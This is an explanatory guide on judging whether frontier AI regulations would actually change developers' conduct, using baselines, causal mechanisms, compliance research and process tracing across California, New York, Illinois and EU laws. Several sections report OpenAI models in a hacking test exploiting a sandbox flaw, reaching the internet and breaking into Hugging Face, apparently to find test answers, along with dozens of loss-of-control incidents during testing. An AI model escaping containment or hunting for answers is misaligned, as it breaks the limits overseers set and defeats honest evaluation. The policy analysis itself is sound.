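# Would a Proposed Frontier AI Rule Change What Developers Do? How to Assess Feasibility

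## What it means for a frontier AI rule to be feasible and to bind

Frontier AI models are the most capable of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others. Since 2023 governments have drafted, and in some places passed, rules aimed specifically at these companies. Assessing the feasibility of such a rule means working out, before anyone adopts it, whether it would change what the companies do. The methods come from older fields, mainly policy analysis, political philosophy and climate policy research, where scholars have argued for decades about which proposals anyone could carry out.

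Suppose a legislature orders every frontier developer to publish a document explaining how it looks for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it does when it finds them. If every developer already publishes such a document and would have kept doing so, they all comply on the first day, but the rule doesn't lead to any extra tests or delay any releases.

Real lawmaking has come fairly close to this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes through June 2026. It found that the most demanding US state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The major developers were already doing much of what the laws require.

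Whether a legislature will adopt the rule, whether developers will obey it, and whether it will change what they do are separate questions. For example, suppose a law requires developers to wait 60 days before some step, and they all take it on day 40. They have broken the law, but it has still made them wait 40 days longer than they otherwise would have.

For the third question, a rule binds if it makes developers act differently from how they would have acted without it. Their expected conduct without the rule is the baseline, which can change over time and so may differ from what they do today. For example, if competition would have led a developer to stop publishing its safety document in two years, a law that keeps the developer publishing it binds, even though an observer would see no change.

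Whether a rule binds also depends on the developer and on how much the rule demands. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). A law requiring a ten-day wait would change little at Anthropic as long as it kept its promise. A law requiring 60 days, the low end of what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends, would add 46 days. For a developer with no such practice, even the ten-day law would bind. The law's scope also matters, because Anthropic's promise covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A ten-day law for every new model would therefore cover some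 that Anthropic's own practice leaves out.

If the bills that pass are the ones that resemble what companies already do, the features that help a rule pass may also keep it from binding. The CSIS pattern rests on a handful of bills, so this is only a tendency for drafters to watch for.

### Feasible, possible and probable

People use these words loosely. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) distinguishes them and defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". Anthropic's 14-day wait can illustrate all three words.

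It is possible for Anthropic to keep its newest model out of AI research for 14 days if it can control who has access to the model and distinguish research on future models from other work, because these assumptions are consistent with each other. It is feasible if there is also evidence for the assumptions, and there is some. Anthropic runs its own models and has already delayed the full internal deployment of one of them. It is probable because Anthropic also has a reason to do it. It has publicly promised to, and its chief executive is asking legislators to require something similar of everyone.

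Feasible things are therefore a subset of possible things, and many of them will never happen. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, points out that Australia could invade Tuvalu but almost certainly won't. In arguments about AI rules, people often say "infeasible" when they mean "unlikely to pass this year". That may be true and worth knowing, but it concerns adoption, and we learn little from it about what the rule would do once adopted.

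### Which constraints, and whose

*On the notion of political feasibility* (Majone, 1975), an early attempt to clarify the term, defines a proposal as feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints. Engineers and economists can usually name the constraint a plan violates, but people who call a plan politically infeasible often can't. Majone thought they frequently meant political cost or bad timing. He wanted analysts always to name the constraint, and he sorted political constraints into three groups: limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its benefits and costs, and institutional limits.

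Frontier AI legislation shows why it helps to name the specific constraint on a rule. Legislators in New York and California both put mandatory outside evaluation of models in their bills and later removed it, in New York after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. Illinois then approved a bill that contains it, so the earlier removals did not show that the requirement was politically infeasible across the United States. The obstacle was specific to the negotiations in the first two states, perhaps who would bear the cost and how much influence they had, and a forecast that named it would have held up better. A presidential order created a different, institutional constraint in December 2025 by setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Any state legislature now has to consider that task force, regardless of how much support a bill has.

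In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as a relation between agents, their possible actions, the outcomes they seek and the historical context. They propose two tests, one categorical and one comparative, which Silva restates in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (2019). The categorical test asks whether some agent could perform an action that would bring the outcome about. Only hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, can make a proposal fail this test. The comparative test asks how likely the outcome is, given the action, and here soft constraints (money, institutions, culture and other people's motivation) count as well. Soft constraints can change over time. An agency with nobody who can audit a data centre cannot check this month how a company uses its chips, but it might be able to in two years if it starts hiring.

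Very few proposals for frontier AI break a law of nature, so their feasibility depends almost entirely on the comparative test, and its result depends on who is acting. Silva gives the example of a healthcare bill. A senator can help it along just by voting for it, while a group of volunteers with day jobs would need far more time and money to do the same.

Some apparent disagreements shrink once the agent has a name. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and hold that the US government could make American companies slow down today with essentially no further preparation. Amodei's worry is that authoritarian states would build AI first, which bears on a pause everywhere,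 and no single government can order that. The forecasters are talking about one government and the companies under its jurisdiction. Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, concern whether a pause is a good idea. Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, warn against exactly this slide from desirability to feasibility. (The two camps do still disagree, and sharply, about whether a US pause would be wise.)

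Southwood points out that many of the groups that matter in politics are not agents, a problem the agent-based view does not handle well. "The frontier developers" have no common board and cannot decide anything as a group. Each of them could stop training tomorrow, but whether they could stop together is a separate question, since each may be unwilling to stop alone. A law can bring about the joint action that the companies cannot produce themselves, which is one of the better reasons to want a rule. So a record of failed voluntary restraint is weak evidence that a mandatory version would fail.

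### Three principles of a sound assessment

From several decades of argument about climate policy, Jewell and Cherp extract three principles, and they carry over to AI with little alteration.

The first is causal reasoning. A measure is feasible if some chain of events leads to it, and infeasible if something blocks every such chain, so the assessor has to write the chain down and look for evidence on each link. For a frontier AI rule, the relevant chain is a causal mechanism, meaning the motives, constraints and actions through which a cause produces its effect. In the waiting period example, a developer uses its newest model for research because that brings the next model sooner, which wins customers and keeps rivals from pulling ahead. A waiting period temporarily removes the newest model from that chain but leaves the motive in place, so the developer will look for another route, perhaps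 by relying more on the previous model or by releasing small updates that fall outside the legal definition of a new one. Such a move is an adaptation, a change by which a developer meets a rule or leaves its scope while keeping what it wanted from the old conduct. An assessment that assumes X will end because the rule forbids it leaves out the developer's response, which is the link most likely to fail.

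The second principle is comparison. A list of obstacles cannot show whether a measure is feasible, because every measure has obstacles. Jewell and Cherp's model case is a study by Jenkins of carbon prices in the United States. Businesses and consumers were already known to resist carbon taxes, but Jenkins estimated the highest price they would tolerate and found it about two orders of magnitude below the damage that the carbon does. That comparison supported the advice to use other policies as well. For AI rules, the useful comparisons are between versions of a rule, between strengths of the same version, and between the proposal and past rules. For example, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, compared with about two weeks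 for a 14-day period. Both estimates have wide uncertainty, but they are more useful to a legislator than knowing only that waiting periods cause delay.

The third principle is that an assessment should treat its audience's choices as open and predict everyone else's. Jenkins treated businesses and households as constraints and American policymakers as free to choose, because he was advising the policymakers. An assessment for a legislature should likewise predict how developers will react and leave the legislature's own vote open. If the audience is a developer's board, the assessment should predict the vote and leave the developer's reaction open. It would be a mistake to tell a legislator that a strict rule can't pass when she holds one of the deciding votes, or to assume that she controls things she doesn't, such as what a company in another country will do.

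This also helps with a dispute about cost. Jewell and Cherp (2020) judge political feasibility by what an action costs the relevant actors and whether they can bear it. Southwood objects that an action can be costly without being infeasible, and that people sensibly consider very costly options when the alternatives are worse. For a frontier AI rule, both points seem right, but for different people. Costs to developers belong in the forecast because they drive evasion and lobbying. Legislators who read the assessment should weigh their own costs themselves.

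### How developers train a frontier model, and where rules take hold

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts with nearly random weights. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Further training then gets the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The developer can offer the finished model to customers and also use it internally to write code and run experiments for its successor.

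All of this takes compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform. Compute for a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (The similar term FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Twenty thousand of them at full speed would need about two months. Training at this scale is therefore expensive and hard to hide, which is why so many proposals focus on compute.

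A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The threshold itself only determines which developers have duties under the rule. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a minimum annual revenue of $500 million, while the EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties for frontier models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

A licence is official permission that a developer needs before it can train, use or release a model. Amodei proposes something similar, a government power to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Under this power, a developer can go ahead if the authority does nothing, whereas under a licence it would have to wait.

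The remaining types of rule regulate the pace of development. A pause halts a defined activity for a set time or until some condition is met. Lifland and colleagues suggest that one way to enforce a pause is to require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside users. A waiting period is narrower. For a set time after training a new model, the developer may not use it to improve later ones, but may be free to sell access to it. A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to making models more capable. Minimum shares for other uses can have the same effect. In one example from Lifland and colleagues, at least 70% of compute goes to outside users and at least 25% to safety work that the company must publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else.

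The frontier AI laws enacted by late 2026, in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, mostly require developers above a threshold to assess and address risks and to report serious incidents. Public disclosure is a central duty in the American laws. None of the laws requires a licence or imposes a pause, a waiting period or a research compute cap, and the US federal scheme for testing models before release is voluntary. Stronger rules have been proposed. Amodei's outline for legislation, published in November, includes the blocking power and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. California legislators introduced SB 27 on 8 December. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, it combines a waiting period with a research compute cap but leaves the length of the period and the level of the cap blank for now.

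### The steps of the assessment

1. Write the rule down precisely enough that two readers would agree on who must do what, and establish what developers already do and would do without it.
2. Find the causal mechanisms that sustain the present conduct.
3. Work out how the rule acts on each mechanism, including who could detect a breach and what would follow.
4. Predict how developers would adapt, and what would be left of the rule's effect afterwards.
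5. Compare the forecast with reference cases, past rules similar enough to inform it.
6. Give a verdict that names the actors, the strength of the rule and the date it assumes, with a probability and the evidence that would change it.

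## Specifying the rule and measuring what developers already do

The assessment starts with writing the rule down, which is harder than it sounds. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack in a sandbox, a computing environment whose only route to the open internet was a service that fetched software. According to the company's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. A legislator might respond with a bill requiring developers to report when they lose control of their AI.

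A requirement to report model escapes to the state leaves open whether an escape counts if it happens during a test with the safety filters deliberately switched off, whether it counts if the model does no damage, and how the state would learn of a case the developer left out. Two lawyers could disagree on each of these points. If they did, nobody could forecast the rule's effect or check the forecast later.

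A testable version settles six things. The table sets an invented one beside the incident duty in California's SB 53.

| | Loose proposal | Testable version | SB 53's incident duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers | Companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and earn over $500 million a year | Developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Must do what | Report a loss of control | Publish a report on each case in which a model enters a computer system without permission, tests included | Tell the state about "critical safety incidents", mostly ones that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm |
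| From when | Soon | For cases from 1 July 2027, within 15 days of discovery | Since 1 January 2026, within 15 days of discovery |
| Measured how | Left open | Share of all such cases in the developer's logs that it published on time | No set measure |
| Checked by whom | The state | An outside auditor who can read the logs | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces |
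| With what consequence | Left open | A civil penalty for each missing report | A civil penalty |

The measure is the easiest of the six to skip, but the rest can't be tested without it. It lets an assessor make a forecast that could turn out wrong, such as "in 2028 developers will publish 80% of these cases on time, and without the rule they would have published half."

The last column also shows why OpenAI had no duty to report the July attack under SB 53. Nobody died or got hurt, and as KQED notes, the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state agreed the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

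Jewell and Cherp's 2020 paper on climate targets poses three questions that are useful for checking a draft like this. One of them, "Feasibility of what?", means breaking the goal into actions. To report an intrusion, a developer has to notice it, trace it to its own model, decide that it counts and write it up. Tracing can be slow. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. If the 15 days run from discovery, the rule does nothing to make a slow developer discover intrusions sooner, and gives it a mild reason to stay slow.

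Answering "Feasibility when and where?" means estimating what those actions would cost in a particular setting. Keeping complete logs costs little for a company that already monitors its AI agents closely, but much more for one that would have to build the monitoring first. Answering "Feasibility for whom?" means asking whether each actor can do its part. A frontier developer can pay for logs, but a state office with no technical staff may be unable to read them, in which case the check listed in the "checked by whom" row won't happen.

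### The baseline is a forecast

For the incident rule, a lawsuit provides an unusually good baseline. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's general safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, OpenAI published at most about a third of the incidents when no rule required it to publish any, and a duty to publish them all would have changed its conduct in more than 50 cases.

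But this measurement describes 2026, and a rule adopted now would affect what developers do in 2027 and 2028. Without any new rule, the share might rise. The lawsuit makes concealment look riskier, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. The share might also fall if developers are sued for failures they disclose but not for those they keep quiet about. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed any containment failure.

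Suppose an assessor thinks the share would rise from a third today to a half by 2028 without the rule, and to 80% with it. The rule's effect is then 30 percentage points. Comparing 80% with today's third would overstate the effect as 47 points. If conduct would have worsened without the rule, comparing with today's share would understate the effect.

The forecast should cover each developer separately, because developers differ a lot, and it should account for other laws. The Great American AI Act, a federal bill, has framework duties that closely track those of the states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Those duties would add little for a company already under California's law. If the federal law also displaced the state laws, the baseline would be what the states would otherwise have enforced or added, and the federal law's effect could be negative.

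### Why high compliance may mean little

The best-known argument on this point comes from research on treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally keep the treaties they sign, partly because they negotiated terms that suited them. It attributes most violations to vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time that change takes, and considers deliberate cheating rare. It therefore recommends clearer rules, technical help and discussion, and treats sanctions as mostly a waste of effort.

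In reply, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepted that compliance was high and asked how far each treaty had moved states from what they would have done anyway, which it called the depth of cooperation. If states expect weak enforcement, they will tend to write shallow treaties that everyone can keep, and the historical record will fill up with treaties that states obeyed without sanctions. The more a treaty makes its members give up, the more each gains by cheating while the others comply, and the larger the punishment needed to deter cheating. So we can't infer from compliance with shallow treaties whether deep ones would survive without enforcement.

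Legislatures make the same kind of selection. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed which employees the law protects when they report dangers. Companies' compliance with the remaining provisions would be roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict, and would be little evidence of how companies would treat the provisions that were removed.

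High compliance doesn't prove that a rule is shallow, because a demanding rule with strong enforcement would produce the same record. Only a baseline of what developers did before the rule can distinguish the two cases. Chayes and Chayes's work is still useful when a developer falls short, because a breach caused by vague wording needs a different remedy from one caused by the temptation to cheat.

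### What developers did before the laws

Before any of these laws took effect, developers had made two rounds of public promises, and researchers have scored both.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the request of the White House, including on outside testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

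A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, so the study measures disclosure better than it measures security. It also has no baseline, so OpenAI might have done most of what earned its 83% even if it had made no commitments to the White House.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would identify and manage severe risks, and CSIS counts 20 signatories. Twelve companies went on to publish one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. So most signatories did the thing that was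 easy to check, which was to publish a document, and the documents committed them to rather little by the standards of other industries. (The criteria are stricter than anything the companies signed, so a low score is not a broken promise.)

Developers also weakened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI amended its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training stronger models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards for them. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red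 lines.

Publishing a framework had become normal among the large developers and would probably have continued, but the promises in those frameworks that would have been hardest to keep were getting weaker. For forecasting a baseline, this is probably the most important fact about the voluntary period.

### The record of the laws so far

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can and that transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments. That description fits SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state an assessment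 of the risks from using their models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Each developer decides what goes into its framework and can change it, even to withdraw a commitment, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Most of the companies it covers already had frameworks, so the duty to publish one changed little about what they did. The duty to follow the framework was new. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching that duty with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework appeared to require extra safeguards against misbehaviour for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

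*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a stronger accusation that the group made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law, promising to place each new model in one of several risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies.

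This is odd under either theory of compliance. OpenAI wrote the requirement itself, and publishing a few numbers takes little effort, so it can't have been very tempted to cheat unless the numbers were embarrassing. Chayes and Chayes would suspect confusion between two overlapping documents. Watching OpenAI's next few releases is a simple way to test this. If OpenAI publishes tiers once someone has pointed out the gap, confusion is the better explanation. If it still doesn't, it either reads its own promise differently or has a reason to avoid publishing them.

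California has not used SB 53 to settle the question. Its lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes in its practices. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. An assessor shouldn't credit SB 53 with whatever the suit achieves, although a law that makes companies publish their safety promises may make it easier to sue them for breaking those promises.

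*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that governments can make better rules later. On that view, another test of whether the law binds is whether the state learns things it wouldn't otherwise have learned. It may have learned a good deal from the confidential risk reports, which outsiders can't see. But its information on the largest known incident came from OpenAI's voluntary announcement and then from the attorney general's investigators. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since proposed measures including mandatory third-party oversight and minimum safety standards, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

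The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, though the Act still applies to Meta. The European Commission could not fine these providers until August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

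The evidence on incident reporting is not encouraging. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two cases involving OpenAI, one at RubyGems, a software repository, in May 2026 and one at an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU and has not said whether it reported the second. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the legal duty may be part of the reason. This matches Chayes and Chayes's diagnosis, and a drafter can respond by defining a reportable incident more precisely.

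New York and Illinois have no meaningful compliance record yet. New York adopted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to closely match California's SB 53, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its duties are already part of the baseline for companies covered by SB 53. One real change is the deadline for reporting an incident, which will be 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

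Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies two differences from the other states' laws. Large developers must undergo independent audits, and they must run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who raised one. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, CSIS notes. But the companies agreed to those tests voluntarily and could withdraw. The Illinois audit is probably the part of the three state laws most likely to bind, because it makes outside checks mandatory. An auditor comparing OpenAI's releases with its framework would also have had to deal with the missing tiers.

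### Telling whether a rule caused a change

If a developer's conduct changes after a law passes, the law may have caused the change, or something else may have. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a good case to practise on because its history is fairly clear.

The simplest method is to compare what developers did before and after a rule. Before May 2026, OpenAI had the Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. Afterwards it also had a second document with four risk categories, including loss of control. But SB 53, the European duties, New York's law and growing public worry about AI agents all fall within the same period, and any of them could have caused the change. The "before" period also has to start before the bill is debated, because companies often change their conduct during the debate and sometimes help to write the bill. Anthropic published a transparency framework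 in 2025 explicitly as a model for legislators, so a law that resembles a company's practice may have been based on it.

A comparison with developers outside the law's scope can rule out some of these explanations. If a company that the law doesn't cover makes the same change, the law probably wasn't necessary for it. Magic and Cohere, two much smaller AI companies, published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, when no American law required one. So OpenAI would very likely have had some framework in 2026 without SB 53. The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI would have published the new document's particular contents without the law, since neither company published anything like it. The comparison is also weak because the laws cover nearly every company resembling OpenAI, so the ones left differ from it in size, products and press exposure.

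With so few companies, it helps to look closely at a single case. In this method, which political scientists call process tracing, the investigator works out what evidence each explanation should have left and then looks for it. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera 1997) describes several tests, two of which are especially useful here.

A hoop test checks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if the explanation is true. Failing the test seriously weakens the explanation, while passing only means it hasn't been ruled out. A smoking gun test checks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true. Finding that evidence strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it proves little.

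An example with invented numbers shows how the two tests differ. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a law caused a change. A hoop test looks for evidence that would turn up 95% of the time if the law was the cause and 60% of the time if it wasn't. Finding that evidence raises the assessor's confidence only to 61%, while not finding it lowers confidence to 11%. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would turn up 30% of the time if the law was the cause and 3% of the time if it wasn't. Finding that evidence raises confidence from 50% to 91%, while not finding it lowers confidence only to 42%.

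The first claim is that legal duties caused OpenAI to write the Frontier Governance Framework. One hoop test is whether OpenAI knew of the duties when it wrote the document. The claim passes, because California's governor had signed SB 53 in September 2025 and the European duties already applied. The smoking-gun evidence is that OpenAI told Forlini the framework shows how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". A company would be unlikely to describe a document that way if it had written it for other reasons.

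Although the framework serves as OpenAI's compliance document in California, much of its structure seems to come from the EU, so an assessor would be wrong to credit all of it to SB 53. All four of the framework's risk categories, including harmful manipulation, appear in the EU's Code of Practice, which also calls for signatories to define risk tiers. CSIS finds that American bills cover weapons, cyberattacks and usually loss of control, and lists large-scale manipulation among the risks that the EU adds.

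A stronger claim is that the laws changed how OpenAI assesses its models before release. This claim must also pass a hoop test. If OpenAI had begun assessing models by the new tiers, the tiers should appear in the reports it published with its next releases. None of the three reports mentions them, and all three follow the Preparedness Framework, as earlier reports did. The public evidence suggests that the laws led OpenAI to produce a new document but changed little about how it assesses models. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, but only someone with access to its records, such as an auditor or the attorney general, could find out.

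## Finding what sustains developers' current conduct

Frontier developers scale up their models fast and start using new ones internally early, including for research on the next model. A legislature that wants to slow either practice needs to know why developers do it. If a developer hurries only because it fears rivals getting ahead, a two-month wait that applies to everyone does it little harm, and it may even welcome the law. But if it hurries because each month of delay postpones revenue, the same law costs it two months of revenue whatever its rivals do, and it will look for a way around it.

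### Listing the mechanisms and testing them

One way to list the mechanisms that might sustain current conduct is to take a single decision and ask who would object to delaying it. Say a developer considers waiting two months before using a new model for research. The chief executive would worry about rivals. The finance chief would have revenue forecasts to defend and data centres to pay for. Researchers would lose their best tool, and some staff would think the delay holds back medical discoveries. Lawyers would object if the developer planned to coordinate the delay with a competitor. Security engineers, safety researchers and whoever deals with nervous customers would welcome the delay. Each reaction points to a candidate mechanism, though some won't matter much.

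Economists who advise poorer countries face a similar problem, because fixing most of what is wrong with a country may not make its economy grow. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare Ghana and Thailand since 1970. Schooling expanded more in Ghana than in Thailand, yet income per person stagnated in Ghana and boomed in Thailand. A shortage of schooling was apparently not what held Ghana back.

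Economists call the obstacle that matters most the "binding constraint", which is a different idea from a rule that binds. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to look for it, and *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) summarizes that advice as four signs. A constraint is probably binding if people would pay a lot to relax it, growth responds when it changes, people try to bypass it, and those who depend on it least do best.

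For frontier developers, the question is what holds back restraint, so the constraint is whatever stops a company from slowing down. The four tests become:

- Would slowing down in spite of the constraint cost the developer a lot?
- When the constraint eases, does the developer slow down?
- Does the developer try to work around it?
- Do developers that are less exposed to it go slower?

There are too few frontier developers to run these tests statistically. Lippolis notes that even anecdotes can count as evidence if they fit into a coherent causal story, and much of the evidence about AI companies is anecdotal.

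### Money, chips and research

Revenue and investors are obvious candidates for what sustains developers' current conduct. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic listed in November. A company that has sold shares on the promise of rapid growth will find it awkward to explain a voluntary slowdown to its shareholders.

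If investor pressure were the main constraint, Google and Meta should show more restraint than OpenAI and Anthropic, because their advertising income lets them wait longer for AI to earn money. They don't obviously do so. The Future of Life Institute found that all four have weakened or dropped promises to pause. This is only weak evidence against investor pressure as the main explanation, because Google and Meta also have shareholders who care about AI.

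Spending on chips and data centres is a second financial factor that may sustain developers' current conduct. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. A company that has made this bet still owes rent and loan payments, and an idle chip earns nothing while it ages, so the company has a reason to keep its chips busy. The money already spent shouldn't affect its next decision in strict economic terms, because training faster won't recover it. The chips also don't have to be used for training, since they can serve customers instead. A rule that shut data centres down would therefore conflict with this incentive, while one that limited only research would barely affect it.

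The usefulness of new models in AI research is a much better explanation for their early internal use. A company with no competitors would still want to use its best model to help build the next one. Axios reports that Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and a securities filing in October put the figure for September above 90%. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

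During a waiting period, researchers keep the older model, so they lose only the newest model's advantage over it. That loss may be slight after a small upgrade and could be large after a big jump. A developer could measure it by giving the new model to half of its research teams for a month and comparing their progress with that of the rest. An assessor who can get such figures will learn more from them than from public statements.

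### What people in the companies believe

Developers' beliefs determine how strongly the other mechanisms affect them. People who expect AI to cure diseases have a reason to hurry even without rivals, and people who think their own company is the most careful have a reason to want it to be first. Fear of the technology gives people a reason to slow down, including some at the top of these companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writing that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

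Pachocki's company kept scaling, and expectations about rivals could explain why. A leader who thinks the race is dangerous but expects rivals to continue regardless may conclude that slowing down alone would give up the company's position without making anyone much safer. Beliefs about what rivals will do can therefore matter more than beliefs about AI, and they may be easier for a law to change.

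### Competition law

Companies that would slow down together but not alone could in principle agree to do so. But US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back new products looks a lot like one. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies could break the law even by sharing safety research directly, so a government or private body has to act as the go-between.

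Competition law helps explain why companies haven't agreed to stop racing, but not why each one races, since it doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself. This obstacle matters little for a mandatory rule, because companies can obey a statute without agreeing with each other to do so. It could be decisive for a voluntary scheme. The government could test this by promising not to prosecute a joint slowdown. If the companies still didn't agree to one, competition law wasn't what had held them back.

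### What already favours restraint

In July, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development. No rule required this, and no rival had promised to do the same. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". So an alarming enough incident can lead a developer to pause some work despite competition, at least for a while.

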